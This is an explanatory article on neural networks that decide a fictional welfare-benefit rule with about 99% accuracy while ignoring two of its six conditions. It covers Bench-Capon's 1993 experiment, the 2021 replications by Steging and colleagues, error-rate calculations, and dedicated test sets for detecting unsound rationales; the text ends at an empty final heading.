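# Neural networks that decide accurately while ignoring a required legal condition

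## The welfare-benefit rule and what it means to ignore a condition

A neural network can learn to decide legal cases with about 99% accuracy on the usual test while ignoring one of the conditions in the legal rule. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, demonstrated this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993). He made up a welfare benefit with six conditions, two of which had little or no effect on his networks' decisions. Cor Steging, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and more data in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), and their networks also scored very well without properly learning those two conditions.

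The work belongs to AI and law, a field that builds and studies computer models of legal reasoning. The programs are classifiers, which assign each case to a class, here eligible or ineligible. A classifier receives a case as a row of recorded facts, or features, such as the claimant's age or the distance to the hospital. A right decision made on the wrong grounds is much harder to spot than a wrong decision, which anyone who knows the right answer can spot. This is a particular worry in law, where a decision has to come with reasons that support it.

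### The six conditions

The benefit is fictional. It would cover a pensioner's expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital, and a claimant must meet all six of these conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
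4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has capital of no more than £3,000.
6. The claimant lives within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

The distance in the last condition is 50 miles. Steging and colleagues wrote the whole rule as a formula, in which ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", and the double arrow for "if and only if":

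$$\text{Eligible}(x) \iff C_1(x) \land \cdots \land C_6(x)$$

$$C_1(x) \iff (\text{female} \land \text{Age} \ge 60) \lor (\text{male} \land \text{Age} \ge 65)$$

$$C_2(x) \iff \text{at least 4 of } \text{Con}_1, \ldots, \text{Con}_5 \text{ are true}$$

$$C_3(x) \iff \text{Spouse} \qquad C_4(x) \iff \lnot\,\text{Absent} \qquad C_5(x) \iff \lnot(\text{Resources} \ge 3000)$$

$$C_6(x) \iff (\text{in-patient} \land \text{Distance} < 50) \lor (\text{out-patient} \land \text{Distance} \ge 50)$$

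The formula and the wording differ for a claimant with exactly £3,000 in capital, who meets the condition as worded but fails it in the formula. Capital in the data can be any whole number of pounds up to 10,000, so the mismatch applies to only one value and has no visible effect on the results.

Twelve features carry everything that the rule needs. The ranges below are the ones that Steging and colleagues used.

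| Feature | Possible values | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Age | whole numbers, 0 to 100 | 1 |
| Sex | male or female | 1 |
| Contribution in each of five years (five features) | true or false | 2 |
| Spouse of the patient | true or false | 3 |
| Absent from the UK | true or false | 4 |
| Capital resources, in pounds | whole numbers, 0 to 10,000 | 5 |
| Patient type | in-patient or out-patient | 6 |
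| Distance to the hospital, in miles | whole numbers, 0 to 100 | 6 |

Bench-Capon added 52 noise features to these, bringing each case to 64 features. The noise features are recorded facts with no bearing on the correct decision, and in the 2021 version they are whole numbers between 0 and 100. Much of the appeal of neural networks in law was the hope that nobody would have to analyse the legal problem first. Without that analysis, nobody can know which facts matter, and the easiest course is to feed in every fact on file. Bench-Capon therefore wanted to see whether the irrelevant facts did harm, and he found that they made little difference.

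Bench-Capon gave the six conditions different forms to reflect the kinds of condition in real benefit rules. The spouse and absence conditions are yes/no tests, each on one feature. The capital condition is a threshold on a single number. The contributions condition is a count that requires contributions in any four of the five years, so no particular year is essential.

The age and distance conditions are interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Sex matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64, so a woman of 62 qualifies but a man of 62 does not. Living 74 miles from the hospital counts in favour of a claimant whose spouse is an out-patient and against one whose spouse is an in-patient, so distance alone neither helps nor hurts a claim. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR), because the condition holds when exactly one of "far away" and "in-patient"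 is true. Bench-Capon called the condition somewhat peculiar, and a legislature seems unlikely to enact it, but it makes a demanding test.

*Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, a later description of the data by Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues, lists the conditions from the expected easiest to the expected hardest for a network to learn: spouse, absence, capital, contributions, age with sex, and distance with patient type. The 1993 networks missed the last two.

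### How a network learns from decided cases

Bench-Capon's networks were multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, whose nodes form layers. The input layer has one node for each of the 64 features. The output layer has a single node, whose value runs from 0 (not entitled) to 1 (entitled). One or more hidden layers sit between them. Each node outside the input layer multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and converts the sum into its own value. The smallest network in the experiment had one hidden layer of 12 nodes, which makes 780 weights. Another had two hidden layers (24 and 6 nodes), and the third had three (24, 10 and 3).

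Training sets the weights and biases. The training program feeds a decided case into the input layer, computes the output, and compares it with the correct decision. If the two differ, the program adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many cases until the outputs are close enough to the correct answers, at which point the network has converged. Nobody enters the rule at any stage. The network computes what it does because its weights reproduced the answers in the training cases.

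Bench-Capon trained the three networks on 2,400 cases, half of them from eligible claimants. He tested them on 2,000 new cases, generated by the same program with a different random seed, because a network might fit its training cases but fail on new ones. The networks decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the test cases correctly. A program that approved every claimant would have an accuracy of about 50%, so the networks had clearly learned a great deal about the benefit. Bench-Capon thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

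But the same generator produced the training and test sets, so test accuracy measures how often the network is right on that generator's mix of cases. It is a single number for the whole rule and does not separate the contributions of individual conditions.

### Why Bench-Capon invented a rule

The title of the 1993 paper refers to open texture, a term from legal philosophy. A legal concept has open texture when its meaning is clear enough in ordinary cases but no definition settles every case in advance. "Good cause" for a late claim is an example. Most people would accept a stay in intensive care as good cause and reject simple forgetfulness, but officials and courts have to decide the cases in between one at a time. Such concepts are hard to handle in a program that works from explicit rules, because somebody has to say what the concept covers before the program can apply it.

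Bench-Capon lists several approaches researchers had already tried: asking the user to settle the doubtful question, writing down an expert's judgement, running competing rules against one another, and reasoning from past cases. All of them needed an expert and much skilled labour. Neural networks seemed to avoid this, because a network given enough decided cases might learn how decision-makers apply a vague concept without anyone having to explain it.

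That hope is hard to test. If nobody fully understands a field of law, nobody can tell whether a network decides its cases on the right grounds. Bench-Capon therefore used an artificial problem. He had written the rule himself, so he could check the network against each condition in the rule. He could also generate as many cases as he liked, with whatever properties an experiment required.

He acknowledges that a benefit with six sharp conditions is not really open-textured, and only looks that way to someone who has the decided cases but does not know the rule. He reports that he ran similar experiments with the sharp boundaries blurred and got broadly the same results, though he gives no figures for them. On my reading of the design, the more serious limitation seems to be that the cases do not come from real claimants, which blurring the boundaries cannot fix. *Technical Report on the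 Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* is one of the later works to reuse the data.

 

That technical report (2023) describes them as simulated and "not based on natural distributions". The programmer chose how often claimants fail one condition or several, and which ones. The experiment can therefore show that a highly accurate network may ignore a condition, but not how often this happens in real legal data.

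### What counts as ignoring a condition

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij present one case from their data. The claimant is an 84-year-old woman who paid four of the five contributions, missing only the first. She is not absent from the country, and she has £1,569. Her husband, the patient, is an out-patient at a hospital 74 miles from where she lives. She meets all six conditions, so she is eligible.

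If she were 40 and nothing else changed, she would fail condition 1 but still meet conditions 2 to 6: four contributions out of five are enough, £1,569 is below the limit, and 74 miles is more than the 50 required for an out-patient's wife. The rule requires all six conditions, so the correct decision would be to refuse. A network that ignores the age condition would approve her, just as it approved her at 84. Bench-Capon's networks with one and two hidden layers behaved this way. When the other five conditions held, their output stayed close to 1 even for very low ages.

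An ignored condition, then, is one whose failure, when all the others hold, leaves the classifier's decision unchanged. Writing f(x) for the decision on case x, the classifier ignores condition i when

$$\lnot C_i(x) \land \bigwedge_{j \ne i} C_j(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{eligible}$$

for every such case, or in practice for nearly every one.

The definition requires the other five conditions to hold because only then does the right answer depend on age, and only then can a wrong decision be attributed to the age condition. If the 40-year-old is also not the patient's spouse, a network that uses the spouse condition and ignores age will correctly refuse her, even though age played no part in the decision. The definition also concerns the network's decision, not its raw output. If the output drops from 0.99 to 0.90 when the claimant's age falls from 84 to 40, age has some influence inside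 the network, but she still gets the benefit with any cut-off near 0.5.

A network can also use a condition but apply it incorrectly. After Bench-Capon changed the training data, one network began to respond to age, with turning points at about 45 for women and 50 for men. The five-year gap between the sexes was correct, but both thresholds were fifteen years too low. With ages from 0 to 100 and two sexes, 125 combinations fail the age condition. A network that ignores the condition approves all 125 when the other conditions are met. One with sharp thresholds at 45 and 50 wrongly approves 30 of them, and one that ignores sex and applies a threshold of 60 to everybody wrongly approves five, the men aged 60 to 64. Both of these last two networks correctly refuse the 40-year-old woman.

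Another milder fault is a condition that affects the decision in only some of the cases that depend on it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij found something like this in networks trained on Dutch tort law, the law on when a person must repair damage done to someone else. One requirement is imputability, roughly that the harmful act was the person's fault or something else he has to answer for. They trained the networks on 500 artificial cases and then looked at cases in which only imputability was missing. They report that the networks wrongly found a duty to repair the damage in 87.5% of these. Their reported accuracy on the same test, 91.45%, fits better with a figure of about 68%, because only one case in eight lacked imputability and the networks decided the rest correctly. On either figure, imputability made a difference in a minority of the cases where it should have been decisive. These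 figures are averages over 50 training runs, so some networks may have used imputability fairly well and others hardly at all.

The papers discuss all of these faults more broadly, in terms of a network's rationale. Steging and colleagues use this word for the knowledge that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. For a trained network, the practical question is what its output actually depends on, whatever reasons anyone offers afterwards. The rationale is sound when the network decides on the grounds the rule sets, using every condition correctly. Bench-Capon called the rationale of his first networks "inadequate", and the later papers mostly say "unsound". Both words are used for networks that ignore a condition and for networks that apply one badly. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, for instance, Steging and colleagues describe networks that had seen 50,000 training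 cases and used distance and patient type, but not in the way the rule requires, and they count that rationale as unsound too.

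## How accuracy stays high when a condition is missing

A network that ignores the age condition but applies the other five correctly is wrong only about claimants who meet those five but are too young. Any other ineligible claimant fails at least one of the five, so the network still rejects them.

The same reasoning works for any number of ignored conditions. If M is the set of conditions that the network ignores, and it applies the rest correctly, its error rate is

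$$\text{error rate} = P\Big(\bigwedge_{j \notin M} C_j \;\land\; \lnot \bigwedge_{i \in M} C_i\Big)$$

where P stands for the share of test cases that fit the description in brackets: every used condition holds and at least one ignored condition fails. The legal importance of the ignored conditions does not enter into it. A network can therefore score 99% with two conditions missing if very few claimants in the test data fail on those two and on nothing else. Whether that is so depends on how the data came about.

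### Two ways to make up an ineligible claimant

Half the claimants in each dataset are eligible, and the program draws their values at random from the range that satisfies each condition. It divides the ineligible claimants into six equal groups and assigns each group one condition to fail. A set of 2,400 cases has 1,200 eligible claimants and six groups of 200 ineligible ones. The two types of data differ in how the program sets an ineligible claimant's other values.

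In multi-failure data, which Steging and colleagues call type A, the program draws the remaining features at random over their full range. For example, a claimant assigned to fail the spouse condition is not the patient's spouse, and the program picks her age, contributions and capital without regard to the rule. If she is 23, with two contributions and £7,400 in capital, she fails at least four conditions. Steging and colleagues put the average at 4.1 failed conditions per ineligible claimant.

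In single-failure data (type B), the program ensures that a claimant who fails one condition meets the other five. For example, a 71-year-old woman might have a full contribution record and £900, live in the country and at the right distance from the hospital, and fail only because the patient is her brother. Bench-Capon first trained and tested on multi-failure data, then turned to single-failure data after he found the two missing conditions.

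### Bench-Capon's count

To explain the high scores, Bench-Capon calculated how many of 1,200 ineligible claimants a network would refuse if it applied only some of the conditions. He assumed that a condition has an even chance of failing unless the program sets it to fail.

A network that checks only the spouse condition, and treats the other five as satisfied, would refuse the 200 claimants assigned to fail that condition. It would also refuse 500 of the other 1,000, because half of them happen not to be the patient's spouse. Checking one condition out of six would therefore decide 700 of these 1,200 cases correctly, or 58.3%.

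With two known conditions, the network refuses the 400 claimants assigned to those two. It also refuses half of the remaining 800 on one condition and half of the 400 still left on the other, for a total of 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 refusals. With three known conditions, it refuses 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 claimants, and with four it refuses 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175. With four known conditions, it wrongly approves only 25 ineligible claimants. It also approves all 1,200 eligible claimants correctly, so it makes 25 errors in 2,400 cases. Bench-Capon gives the accuracy as 98.95%, "very close indeed" to what his networks had scored.

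The table lists his counts alongside the accuracy the same networks would have on single-failure data. The row for five conditions and the last column extend his arithmetic.

| Conditions used | Ineligible claimants refused (of 1,200) | Accuracy, multi-failure data | Accuracy, single-failure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
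| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | about 1,194 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 100% | 100% |

On multi-failure data, the last two conditions together add one percentage point of accuracy. On single-failure data, each condition adds 8.3 points, because no other condition can identify the cases that fail it.

Bench-Capon remarked that his count "proves little" because it assumes a particular distribution of failures. A later description of the data supports that assumption. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), including Bench-Capon, worked with 2,400 cases of the same benefit. They write that the program decided at random, separately for each remaining condition, whether the claimant satisfied it. If both outcomes were equally likely, one half is the right figure.

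Other kinds of learning program can also decide accurately while missing a required condition. In one experiment, CN2, a program that learns explicit if-then rules from cases, reached 99% accuracy with six rules. The rules included none about distance, only one of the ten needed for the contributions condition, and a false one that refused anyone over 89.

### The general form

For a rule with n conditions, of which the network ignores m, Bench-Capon's count becomes

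$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{m}{n} \times (1-q)^{\,n-m}$$

Here q is the chance that a condition fails when the program has not assigned it to fail. Half of all cases are ineligible, which gives the factor 1/2. In a fraction m/n of these, the assigned failure is a condition the network ignores, and the network correctly refuses the rest. It wrongly approves one of the cases with an ignored failure only if all n − m conditions it uses happen to hold, which has probability (1 − q)^(n − m). For two ignored conditions out of six and q = 1/2, the error rate is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/16 = 1/96, or 25 cases in 2,400. If q = 0 in the same example, each ineligible case fails only one condition, and accuracy is 83.3%.

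Because of the exponent, ignored conditions are harder to detect in longer rules. If a rule had ten conditions and the network ignored two, the error rate at even odds would be 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/256, or one case in 2,560. The network might make no errors on a test set of ordinary size.

The formula treats the conditions as independent, as they are in the generated data, but in real cases they are often correlated. If claimants who are too young also tend to have short contribution records, a network that uses contributions will refuse most of them anyway, so ignoring age reduces accuracy even less. Ignoring a condition reduces accuracy more when people who fail it usually meet the rest.

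### The same count with the 2021 feature ranges

Steging and colleagues generated their multi-failure data by drawing features from ranges they published, so the chance that a condition is met depends on those ranges. For several conditions, that chance is far from 50%. The figures in this subsection are this report's calculations from the published ranges.

| Condition | Chance that it holds when drawn at random |
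|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.38 |
| Contributions | 0.1875 |
| Spouse | 0.5 |
| Not absent | 0.5 |
| Capital | 0.3 |
| Distance and patient type | 0.5 |

The contributions condition is the strictest, because only 6 of the 32 possible five-year records contain at least four contributions. With these odds, an ineligible claimant would fail about 4.0 conditions on average, close to the published 4.1. If every condition had even odds of being met, the average would be 3.5.

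Now take the network that ignores age and distance and applies the other four conditions correctly. In a set of 2,400 cases, 400 claimants have age or distance as their assigned failure. The network wrongly approves such a claimant only if the other four conditions all hold by chance, and the probability of that is

$$0.1875 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.014$$

That is about 1.4% of 400, or roughly 6 claimants. Ignoring a third of the rule therefore lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, to about 99.8%. On single-failure data, the same network still scores 83.3%, because the other conditions always hold there and their odds don't matter.

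A network that used only the contributions, capital and spouse conditions would make about 17 errors in 2,400 cases and score 99.3%, slightly above the best of Bench-Capon's original results. A network that used only contributions and capital would score 98.1%.

The 98.95% estimate is therefore too low for the 2021 data. The 2021 networks trained on 2,400 multi-failure cases scored about 99%, or some 25 errors per 2,400 cases. Ignoring age and distance completely would account for only about 6 of these, so most of the errors must have had another cause, presumably imprecise handling of the contribution count and the capital limit. Bench-Capon's results also suggest errors beyond the ignored conditions, since those networks scored between 72% and 77% on single-failure data, well below the 83.3% of a network that applies four conditions perfectly.

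### A small gap in real law

The second domain that Steging and colleagues studied was Dutch tort law. Their version of the law has ten yes/no features and therefore 1,024 possible cases, of which 112 carry a duty to repair the damage. They list 128 cases that meet every condition if imputability is ignored, and 16 of these lack imputability.

The 16 cases that a network would get wrong by ignoring imputability are 1.6% of the 1,024 cases. Their share falls to about 0.9% in the balanced test sets, where half the cases carry a duty and the 912 negative cases, which include these 16, make up the other half. A network that ignored imputability could therefore score 99.1% on those sets. For unlawfulness, the count is 56 cases, so ignoring that condition would lower accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points. The networks that so often missed imputability still scored 98% to 99% on the balanced test.

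The cases are all the combinations that the formal version of the statute allows, and nobody tuned the example to make a condition redundant. Ignoring imputability lowers accuracy only slightly because few combinations satisfy all the other conditions. Real disputes would not be spread evenly over these combinations.

### When the cost is exactly zero

A classifier can ignore a condition without losing accuracy on a dataset if no case in it fails that condition alone. In the benefit data, a classifier that ignores the higher pension age for men errs only on men aged 60 to 64 who meet every other condition. Možina and colleagues found no such man in their learning data. Every ineligible man of that age also failed another condition, so a learning program did not need to use sex to classify him correctly. They therefore declined to blame the programs for missing it.

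With the 2021 ranges, a multi-failure dataset would need about 43,000 cases before one could expect to find a single man who is refused only because he is between 60 and 64 (the author's calculation). In 2,400 cases the expected number is 0.06, so a dataset of that size probably contains no such man. A classifier could therefore ignore the different ages that the legislature deliberately set for men and women and still decide every case in the dataset correctly.

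### Why other summary scores share the defect

Accuracy is often criticized as a measure, and a reader may suspect that a better one would have caught the problem. Steging and colleagues mention that other measures could replace accuracy as the test of whether a network is good enough to examine further, but they do not try any. The usual alternatives are precision, the share of approvals that are correct; recall, the share of eligible claimants who get approved; and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures agreement between predicted and true classes. On the scale used here, MCC runs from −100 for total disagreement to 100 for total agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

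The table gives these scores for a network that ignores two conditions and applies four perfectly. The author calculated them using 2,400 cases.

| | Multi-failure, even odds | Multi-failure, 2021 ranges | Single-failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 25 | about 6 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| Precision | 98.0% | 99.5% | 75.0% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MCC | 97.9 | 99.5 | 70.7 |

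Accuracy, recall and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) are all calculated from the same four counts: right and wrong approvals, and right and wrong refusals. If the test set has only six claimants who could reveal that the network ignores a condition, switching to a different score does not add more of them. Recall is the least useful here, because a network whose only fault is ignoring conditions never refuses anyone who qualifies, so its recall is perfect. MCC helps when the classes are unequal in size. If 95% of claimants were eligible, a program that approved everybody would have 95% accuracy but an MCC of zero. The classes here are equal, so that advantage does not apply.

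Changing the cases matters far more than changing the score. The table's last two columns show the same network, but its accuracy differs by more than 16 points between them.

Accuracy can also fall after deployment if the mix of claims changes. Suppose a benefits office begins to check the spouse, absence, contribution and capital conditions at the counter and passes on only the claims that meet all four. Every ineligible claim that then reaches the network fails only on age or distance, and the network approves all of them. If half the claims passed on were ineligible, its accuracy would be 50%, even though the network itself had not changed. Accuracy would also fall if people in their fifties heard that the office was paying claimants of their age and began to apply.

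### Which kind of data real claimants would produce

If real cases resembled single-failure data, an ordinary test set would expose an ignored condition. Bench-Capon saw some reason to think they do, since people tend to claim a benefit only when they have some chance of getting it. Most unsuccessful claimants should therefore fail on only one or two of the six conditions and miss the thresholds narrowly. He noted that this assumes claimants have some understanding of the conditions, which he found plausible but too uncertain to justify much confidence in a network's rationale.

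In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues call multi-failure data, in which a claimant can fail several conditions at once, the most realistic because the programmer controls very little of the distribution, "just as in non-artificial datasets". This argument is not persuasive, because it does not follow from nobody controlling who applies for a real benefit that applicants resemble random draws. When age is left to chance in their data, a claimant for a pensioner's benefit is as likely to be 6 as 66, and the typical ineligible claimant fails four of the six conditions. Few benefit offices can receive many claims like that. Two years later, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, written with Bench-Capon, Steging and colleagues were more cautious and allowed that equal numbers of assigned failures might not give a realistic distribution.

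Bench-Capon's argument seems the better of the two on the number of failures. It is less reassuring than it first appears, though, because single-failure data also spreads the failures evenly over the conditions, which real claims probably would not. People know how old they are and whether they are married to the patient, but they are much less likely to know whether they have four relevant contributions. If claimants screen themselves, the failures will be concentrated in the conditions they misjudge. The conditions they understand will hardly ever fail in the data, so a network can ignore those with almost no loss of accuracy.

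Narrow misses would also have a mixed effect. They would lower the accuracy of a network whose age threshold for women is 45, because the ineligible women who apply would be in their late fifties and the network would wrongly approve them. But the file would contain almost no 30-year-olds, so nobody could use it to find out how the network treats them.

If nobody has analysed a concept, nobody can tell from the data whether claimants fail on one condition or several, because that requires knowing what the conditions are. Bench-Capon made this point about his own two training sets. The networks did about equally well on data like their training data, so their success did not show which kind of data they had been trained on.

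### Whether the remaining errors would give the gap away

One could object that the ignored condition should be easy to find from the network's few errors. Each error due to an ignored condition involves a claimant who meets every condition the network uses, so someone who read those six files should notice that the claimants are all too young or live at the wrong distance.

Možina and colleagues in effect ran this test, with CN2 in place of a network. In each round, they split the learning cases at random ten times and picked the case that the program misclassified most often. An expert explained why that claimant did not qualify, and a modified version of CN2 had to find a rule that covered the case and included the expert's reasons. One explanation was that the hospital was too far away for the spouse of an in-patient. A rule about distance and in-patients replaced the false rule about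 people over 89. Its distance threshold was 735, while this version of the data used 750.

The program ended with both distance rules and a fair approximation of the contributions rule, after seven explained cases by the paper's count. It misclassified one of 720 test cases. Accuracy had risen only from 99% to 99.8%, but the rules had improved a great deal. For someone with reliable decisions and an expert at hand, the objection is largely right, and reading the errors takes so little effort that there is little excuse for not doing it.

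The procedure did not recover the role of sex because it stopped when no misclassified cases were left, and ignoring sex had never caused a misclassification. Inspecting errors can reveal a missing condition only if leaving it out causes errors in the cases inspected.

The experiment also had advantages that a benefits office could not count on. Bench-Capon was the only co-author who knew the rule, so the explanations presumably came from him. Without such a person, the office would have 64 facts about each wrongly approved claimant, any of which might be the reason the approval was wrong. A real expert may be able to explain single cases without being able to state the whole rule. Možina and colleagues therefore thought the method suited law, where decisions often come with a short justification. Even so, the reader of the files has to separate errors due to a missing condition from all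 the others. By the calculation above, the 2021 networks made about four times as many errors as the two missing conditions would explain.

The recorded decisions in this example were also all correct, but in practice many are wrong. Možina and colleagues cite research from 2000 suggesting that 20% might be a low estimate for wrongly decided cases in routine administration. The figure is old, but at that rate a file of 2,400 cases would contain 480 wrong decisions, and a network that decided those cases correctly would be marked wrong each time. The six informative cases would be among nearly 500 disagreements. Steging, Renooij and Verheij also point out in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* that legal datasets are often smaller than this. In a test set of 500 cases, a network that ignored both age and distance would make about one error as a result, on average.

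## Test sets in which only one condition can fail

An ordinary test set of 2,400 cases may contain only half a dozen claimants who could reveal that a network ignores age or distance. Someone who knows the rule can write as many such cases as the test requires. Bench-Capon found his two missing conditions this way, and Steging and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. Their "dedicated test set" contains cases in which all the other conditions hold, so the right answer depends only on the remaining one.

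### Building the set

To test the age condition, the tester starts with claimants who meet the other five conditions. The tester then varies age and sex over their full range, runs every case through the trained network and compares each output with the answer under the rule. This doesn't require looking inside the network, so the same cases can test any kind of classifier.

Bench-Capon varied age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, once for men and once for women, but did not report how many cases he made for each step. In their replication, Steging and colleagues used 20 ages and two sexes, and generated 1,000 claimants for each of the 40 combinations. The 1,000 claimants differ in their other features but always satisfy the other five conditions, so the result does not depend on the peculiarities of one invented person. Their distance set has the same form, with 20 distances and two patient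 types.

A single-failure test set does something similar for all six conditions at once, so a low score shows that the network is missing at least one condition, but not which one.

Steging and colleagues use the dedicated sets in a three-step method. The tester first measures ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough, because nobody would use an inaccurate network, whatever grounds it decides on. The tester then designs dedicated sets for selected conditions with the help of someone who knows the law, and finally examines the network's answers on those sets.

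### Reading the result

A score on a dedicated test set is hard to interpret without knowing what a program that always gives the same answer would score. In the 2021 age set, 42.5% of the claimants are eligible (17 of the 40 combinations), which fits ages running from 5 to 100. A program that approved everybody would score 42.5%, and one that refused everybody would score 57.5%. In the distance set, both would score 50%, because exactly one of the two patient types qualifies at any distance.

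The table shows what some simple classifiers would score on the age set.

| Classifier | Ineligible combinations refused (of 23) | Accuracy on the age set |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everybody | 0 | 42.5% |
| Approves everybody aged 20 or over | 6 | 57.5% |
| Refuses everybody | 23 | 57.5% |
| Thresholds at 45 for women and 50 for men | 17 | 85.0% |
| Threshold at 60 for both sexes | 22 | 97.5% |
| Applies the rule | 23 | 100% |

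Two very different classifiers share the score of 57.5%. One pays almost every adult and the other pays nobody. To tell them apart, the tester has to look at eligible and ineligible claimants separately. For a network that ignores conditions, the useful figure is the refusal rate, meaning the share of the set's ineligible claimants whom the network refuses. If it approves all the eligible ones, the refusal rate follows from the accuracy:

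$$r = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here a is the accuracy on the dedicated set and e is the share of eligible claimants in it. The correction is largest when e is high. In the tort-law test for imputability, for example, an accuracy of 91.45% corresponds to a refusal rate of only about 32%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is more useful here than on the balanced tests, because the classes in a dedicated set can be unequal. Steging and colleagues used it in a later experiment on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. In their model of the article, there is a violation when five legal issues are all true, and they built a dedicated set of 5,000 cases for each issue. The networks averaged 99.49 on the ordinary test over 100 runs. They scored at least 99.8 on three of the issues, but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complex.

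Plotting the network's output against age, with one line for women and another for men, gives more detail than a single score. If the network applies the rule, the line for women steps from 0 to 1 at 60 and the line for men at 65. If it ignores the condition, both lines are flat and close to 1. A step at the wrong age means the network has learned the wrong threshold, and two identical lines mean that sex makes no difference to its output.

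The distance test particularly needs a curve, because any classifier that ignores patient type scores exactly 50% on it, however it treats distance. A classifier that approved only people living within 50 miles would score the same as one that approved everybody, but its curve would have a sharp step at 50 miles instead of being flat.

The published curves from 2021 show the mean output of 50 networks, which can hide differences between them. A mean of 0.5 at age 50 could come from 50 networks that each output about 0.5, or from 25 that approve and 25 that refuse.

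These test sets can also miss small errors within a condition. A network that applies the women's threshold to everybody loses only 2.5 points on the age set, because the ages go up in steps of five and it misjudges only the men aged exactly 60. Testing whether a network has learned the different pension ages requires a narrower set of men aged 60 to 64 who meet every other condition. A network that used the women's threshold would wrongly approve all of them and score zero.

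### The 1993 networks

Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 multi-failure cases. After the ordinary test on 2,000 new cases, he plotted the networks' age and distance curves. He also ran the networks on single-failure cases.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.25% | 72.25% | Ignored | Ignored |
| Two | 98.90% | 76.67% | Ignored | Ignored |
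| Three | 98.75% | 74.33% | Used, very imprecisely | Ignored |

The networks with one and two hidden layers responded to neither age nor sex. The network with three hidden layers responded to both, but it treated claimants as old enough at far too young an age and put the thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. The distance curves were flat and close to 1 for all three networks.

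The only network that used age at all was the least accurate on the ordinary test. Bench-Capon concluded that the best-performing network need not have the soundest rationale. The result supports this but doesn't show that learning the age condition reduces accuracy. The gap between the best and worst networks is ten cases in 2,000, and he reports only one result for each network, so the order could easily be due to chance.

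The single-failure test also ranked the networks incorrectly. The network with two hidden layers scored highest, at 76.67%, even though it ignored both conditions. It presumably applied the other four conditions better than the three-layer network did, but a score averaged over all six cannot separate better performance on those four from failure on the other two.

### The 2021 replication

Bench-Capon's paper leaves out many training details, including the learning rate, so Steging and colleagues could not copy the experiment exactly. They kept the sizes of the three networks and trained them with scikit-learn, a software library. They repeated the whole process 50 times with new data each time, which shows how much the results vary by chance. To check whether the original failure came from a lack of data, they trained a second group of networks on 50,000 cases.

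The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for networks trained on multi-failure data. The last two rows are for comparison. The final row describes a network that applies four conditions perfectly and ignores age and distance.

| Training cases and hidden layers | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, one layer | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
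| 2,400, two layers | 98.87 | 72.56 | 53.19 | 50.06 |
| 2,400, three layers | 98.92 | 70.97 | 50.45 | 50.03 |
| 50,000, one layer | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000, two layers | 99.79 | 83.49 | 65.04 | 66.50 |
| 50,000, three layers | 99.78 | 82.89 | 64.45 | 64.20 |
| Always answers "eligible" | 50.00 | 50.00 | 42.50 | 50.00 |
| Four conditions perfect, two ignored | 99.8 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

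The one-layer networks trained on 2,400 cases averaged 50.05% on the distance test, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points over the 50 runs. Hardly any of them can have used the distance condition to a noticeable degree.

The age result is less uniform. The one-layer networks scored 52.14%, almost ten points more than a program that approves everybody, but less than one that refuses everybody. Since their accuracy on the ordinary test was almost 99%, they must have approved nearly all eligible claimants, so they refused about 17% of the ineligible ones. The standard deviation was 4 points, so some networks used age noticeably more than others, and Bench-Capon's three-layer network may have been one of these. In the replication, the three-layer networks had the lowest average on the age set, so nothing suggests that the extra layers help.

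More training data helped, but much less than one would expect from the score on ordinary cases. After 50,000 cases, the one-layer networks decided 99.80% of ordinary cases correctly, but their refusal rates on the dedicated sets were only about 31% for age and 29% for distance. They no longer ignored these conditions in the strict sense, but they would still have paid roughly seven in ten of the set's claimants who were too young but otherwise qualified. A network that approved everyone in their early twenties or older would score about the same on the age set. *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis by Rijsbosch that Steging supervised, enlarged the multi-failure training set further and reached about 90% on single-failure cases, still well below the ordinary score.

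Low scores like these could also mean that the test is too hard for networks of this size. Steging and colleagues therefore created a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise features. Two-layer networks trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases of this benefit scored 99.88% on the age set and 98.14% on the distance set. Small networks can evidently learn both conditions, and they score highly on these tests when they do. Training on single-failure data also considerably raises scores on the full benefit.

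### Tests for all six conditions

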